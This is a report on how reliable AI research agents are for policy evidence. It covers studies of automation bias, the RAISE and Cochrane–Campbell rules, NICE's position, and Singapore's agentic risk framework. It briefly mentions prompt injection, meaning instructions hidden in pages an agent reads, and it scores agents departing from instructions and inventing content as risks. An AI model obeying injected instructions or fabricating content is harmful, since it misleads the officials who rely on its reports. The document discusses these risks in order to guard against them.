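Checking claims does not show how strong the evidence behind them is. Nesta, which builds Policy Atlas, first had a language model judge the strength of evidence. *Five lessons from building evidence-strength scoring into an AI policy tool* describes the replacement, in which a model sorts each document into a category from an established evidence hierarchy. The team tested the sorting on 90 human-labelled samples and chose GPT-5.2 because it was the most accurate.

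An explicit scale is easier to challenge than a model's overall impression. But a category such as "randomised trial" describes a study's design, not how well the researchers carried it out, and a badly run trial can deserve less trust than a careful observational study. Quicker's ratings of bias agreed poorly with those of guideline panels, and it overlooked trials that had reported only some of their results. For now, a person trained in the method probably has to give the final rating. That person can rate only the studies they receive, so even careful ratings will mislead if the selection is biased.

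### Whether people use the chance to check

Citations may encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, showed people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations. Citations raised trust even when the researchers had attached them at random. Participants who checked the citations trusted the answers less.

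Few people may check the references in AI-generated answers. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 undergraduates to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI products. The students hovered over about 22% of the references and clicked on about 12%, even with the product whose references drew the most attention. Their satisfaction mostly stayed above 4 out of 5. This is weak evidence about officials, because the sample was small and the students had nothing at stake, although they were explicitly asked to assess accuracy.

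Wrong suggestions can mislead even experts. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced. The researchers had made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust. An official whose first few spot checks of an AI agent's work find no errors may be similarly vulnerable to later ones.

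Explanations of an AI's output do not reliably help people catch its errors. In a randomised study of 457 clinicians cited in *From model failure to system harm*, systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and image-based explanations gave no significant protection. Checking a research report also takes a lot of work, and in an experiment with 2,784 people cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, participants were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when doing so took extra work.

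More encouragingly, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that, among the studies it covered, automation bias was weak or absent when experts did their usual kind of work. It suggests the difference arose because participants in many other studies had little reason to review the AI's advice properly. In an image-identification experiment described in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants from the US military academy at West Point followed wrong AI advice less often than the general public did. However, the radiologists were also doing familiar work, so expertise is not enough on its own.

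*DeepFact* reports the experiment most similar to a policy official reading an agent's report, because its specialists judged research claims with an AI's verdict in front of them. Its figures for one round of checking can be grouped by whether the specialist and the AI had each been right beforehand.

| Before the specialist saw the AI's verdict | Share of claims | Specialist right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
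| Both right | 44.8% | All |
| Only the AI right | 28.0% | 80% |
| Only the specialist right | 16.1% | 83% |
| Both wrong | 11.2% | None |

The specialists usually kept a correct judgement when the AI disagreed, but when both were wrong at the start, the specialist never corrected the mistake. Overall, when the AI was wrong, the final answer was wrong about half the time. The specialists were also paid to pass hidden tests, an incentive that an official with a deadline does not have.

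Nobody seems to have run an experiment on automation bias in officials who use research agents. The OECD lists automation bias as a risk that needs study when civil servants use AI for policy research. *Evaluating an AI Evidence Intermediary to Improve Research Use* (de Silva et al., 2026) describes a registered trial that will examine whether an AI platform improves the use of evidence by government officials in Sri Lanka. The trial could show whether officials use more evidence, but a test of automation bias would also need to plant errors and count how many the officials miss.

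### RAISE and the joint statement

The most developed rules come from the people who write systematic reviews. Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration (which publishes reviews of social policy), and specialists in review automation started Responsible AI use in Evidence Synthesis (RAISE). *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, by Thomas and Hair, describes how more than 30 authors expanded a first version from September 2024 into three papers. These set out each group's duties, how to build and evaluate tools, and how to choose and use them.

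Before using a tool, a review team asks what it is for, where its training and test data came from, whether anyone has validated it, whether the team can use it properly, and whether its documentation and licences are adequate. The team then uses the tool, uses it with extra precautions, or does not use it. Thomas and Hair also distinguish validating a tool from verifying its output. The team validates a tool for screening or data extraction by showing that it performs well enough on their own review, while a person verifies drafted text or a translated search query.

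In November 2025, Cochrane, Campbell, the health-research organisation JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence (CEE) published a joint statement (Flemyng and colleagues) that applies RAISE to their authors. Under the statement, authors are accountable for the whole synthesis, including the decision to use AI. They may use AI if they can show that it will not make the work less rigorous, and a person must oversee it. Authors must declare any AI that makes or suggests a judgement, for example about which studies to include, how biased they are or how certain the evidence is. They generally don't need to declare AI used to correct spelling or grammar.

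The declaration has to name the tool, its version and the date of use, explain what it did, and justify its use with evidence of its performance. Authors also report the tool's limitations and any interest they have in it. Where practical, they publish their prompts, outputs and code. They should plan all this in the protocol, before the review starts.

The statement calls on tool developers to publish how their systems work, their terms of use, full test results, and known strengths, limitations and biases. Journals may reject papers whose authors ignore the rules, but the four organisations have no comparable power over developers. An author who chooses a tool whose developer withholds this information may be unable to complete the justification.

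Flemyng and colleagues do not specify how well a tool must perform. They call the justification of AI use a key area for further guidance, and tell authors to weigh urgency and resources against the harm an error could do. By April 2026, Thomas and Hair still saw no consensus on an acceptable level of performance. Two teams could therefore examine the same tool, reach opposite decisions and both comply with the guidance. The thresholds in Cochrane's CESAR trial apply only to that trial.

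Flemyng and colleagues also suggest using AI as a safeguard against human error, by making it a second reviewer when only one person screens the abstracts. If that person misses 13% of relevant studies, the AI misses 3.3%, as otto-SR did, and their errors are independent, both would miss only about 0.4% of the relevant studies. In practice their errors would overlap, since unclear abstracts are hard for everyone, but even with a large overlap, fewer studies would be missed than with one person screening alone.

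*Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis*, a guide by the software vendor Nested Knowledge, shows how these rules apply to each stage. The guide is the company's own interpretation of RAISE, and RAISE's authors have not endorsed it. Nested Knowledge also sells tools for several of the stages.

| Stage | What RAISE allows, in the vendor's reading |
|---|---|
| Search | AI for scoping, or to supplement a traditional search |
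| Screening | AI that the team has validated within the review |
| Data extraction | AI whose output people review |
| Study quality | AI as a supplement to human judgement |
| Combining results | No language models for synthesis across studies |
| Writing | Summaries of simple elements within one study |

A research agent runs its own search and writes a summary across studies. On this reading, a team could use the agent's report to explore a topic or look for overlooked studies, but could not present it as an evidence synthesis. Thomas and Hair make the same distinction on a slide that reads "Summarisation is not synthesis". The joint statement does not cover a ministry that publishes an agent's report on its own website.

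### Rules for public bodies

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises England's health service on which treatments to offer. *Our position on the use of AI in evidence generation and reporting* (August 2024) applies to companies and others that submit evidence to NICE. Like the joint statement, it requires them to declare their use of AI and holds them accountable for everything they submit. It also tells them to discuss their plans with NICE beforehand, to use AI only where it has demonstrable value, and to present simpler, more explainable methods first if these would work. Under its principle of "augmentation, not replacement", a capable and informed person has to stay involved.

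NICE is more explicit about security than Flemyng and colleagues are. It requires submitters to show what they have done to prevent attacks such as prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the AI will read. This is relevant to research agents, which read pages that anyone can write.

NICE's *How this position statement was developed* lists search strategies and screening among the better-established possible uses of AI, and data extraction and code for meta-analysis among the less established. This is consistent with RAISE's caution about AI search, because a model that drafts a database query for a librarian does a different task from an agent that searches the web and chooses what to read.

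Disclosure rules have had some effect. *Reporting of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in NICE Clinical Guidelines* examined NICE's guidelines and its appraisals of treatments. Published appraisals described what the AI was for but gave little detail about its validation, performance or limitations. Every appraisal still in progress that reported AI use covered human checking, performance and limitations. This suggests that declarations are becoming more useful, although a fuller declaration does not prove that a review is more accurate. NICE also aims to halve the staff time per piece of guidance by 2030, which could leave less time for the checks it asks others to make.

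Government rules for officials can fail to cover this use of AI. Britain's Department for Business and Trade published a framework for evaluating its own generative AI (DBT, 2024). It recommends a small trial, ideally one that randomly assigns users to the tool or a comparison group, with data from before the trial and a follow-up with both groups afterwards. This is a more demanding test than either NICE or the joint statement requires. But the framework is for services that the public uses, so it would not apply to an official who asks an agent for a private briefing, even if the briefing shaped a rule affecting the whole country.

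Rules also have to reach the people who use the tools. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026), a survey in several countries, found that frontline workers used generative AI at least as much as other staff but knew less about the rules. Most public-sector use came from individuals adopting ChatGPT, Copilot or Gemini rather than from employers introducing them. The survey recommends building guidance into training and into the tools themselves. For instance, a department could configure its agent to attach a search log and the responsible official's name to every report.

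### Rating a research agent's risks in Singapore

*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) describes the Agentic Risk and Capability Framework, a method for deciding which safeguards an agent needs. Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, helped to develop it. An organisation lists an agent's components, design and capabilities, then looks up the associated risks in a register. It scores each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood. Risks that reach the organisation's thresholds on both scales require technical controls.

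One worked example is a hypothetical agent called Researcher, which plans a search, reads the web and writes a report. The thresholds are 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood.

| Risk | Impact | Likelihood | Main reason for the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented or false content | 4 | 5 | Accuracy is a core feature, and models often invent content |
| Unreliable websites | 4 | 5 | Models have repeated satire as fact |
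| Prompt injection | 4 | 5 | Real attacks have succeeded |
| Errors passing between agents | 4 | 4 | No agent checks the previous one's statements |
| False information in the agent's memory | 3 | 1 | Users should check the output, and few people can alter the memory |
| Behaviour that departs from instructions | 2 | 1 | A person verifies the output, and the task is narrow |

The method is quick and requires an organisation to write down its assumptions so that others can dispute them. Khoo and colleagues count ten risks that need controls, although their detailed table marks only nine. They acknowledge that nobody has yet tested the framework empirically.

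The last two rows assume that a person will check the report, but the experiments gave evidence against this assumption. Correcting it would not change the result here, because both risks score only 1 for likelihood. It could change the result for an organisation that gave other risks a low impact score for the same reason.

More seriously, the register has no entry for relevant evidence that the agent fails to find. Its entry on unreliable websites covers only what the agent reads. One recommended control, prioritizing results from verified, high-quality domains, would keep out some bad pages but could also rank small studies and local reports lower. A department looking for rare harms would have good reason to add missed evidence to the register as a risk and score it at least 4 on both scales. Guardrails and source links would do little to control that risk, so the department would need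 to pay for a second search by a person.
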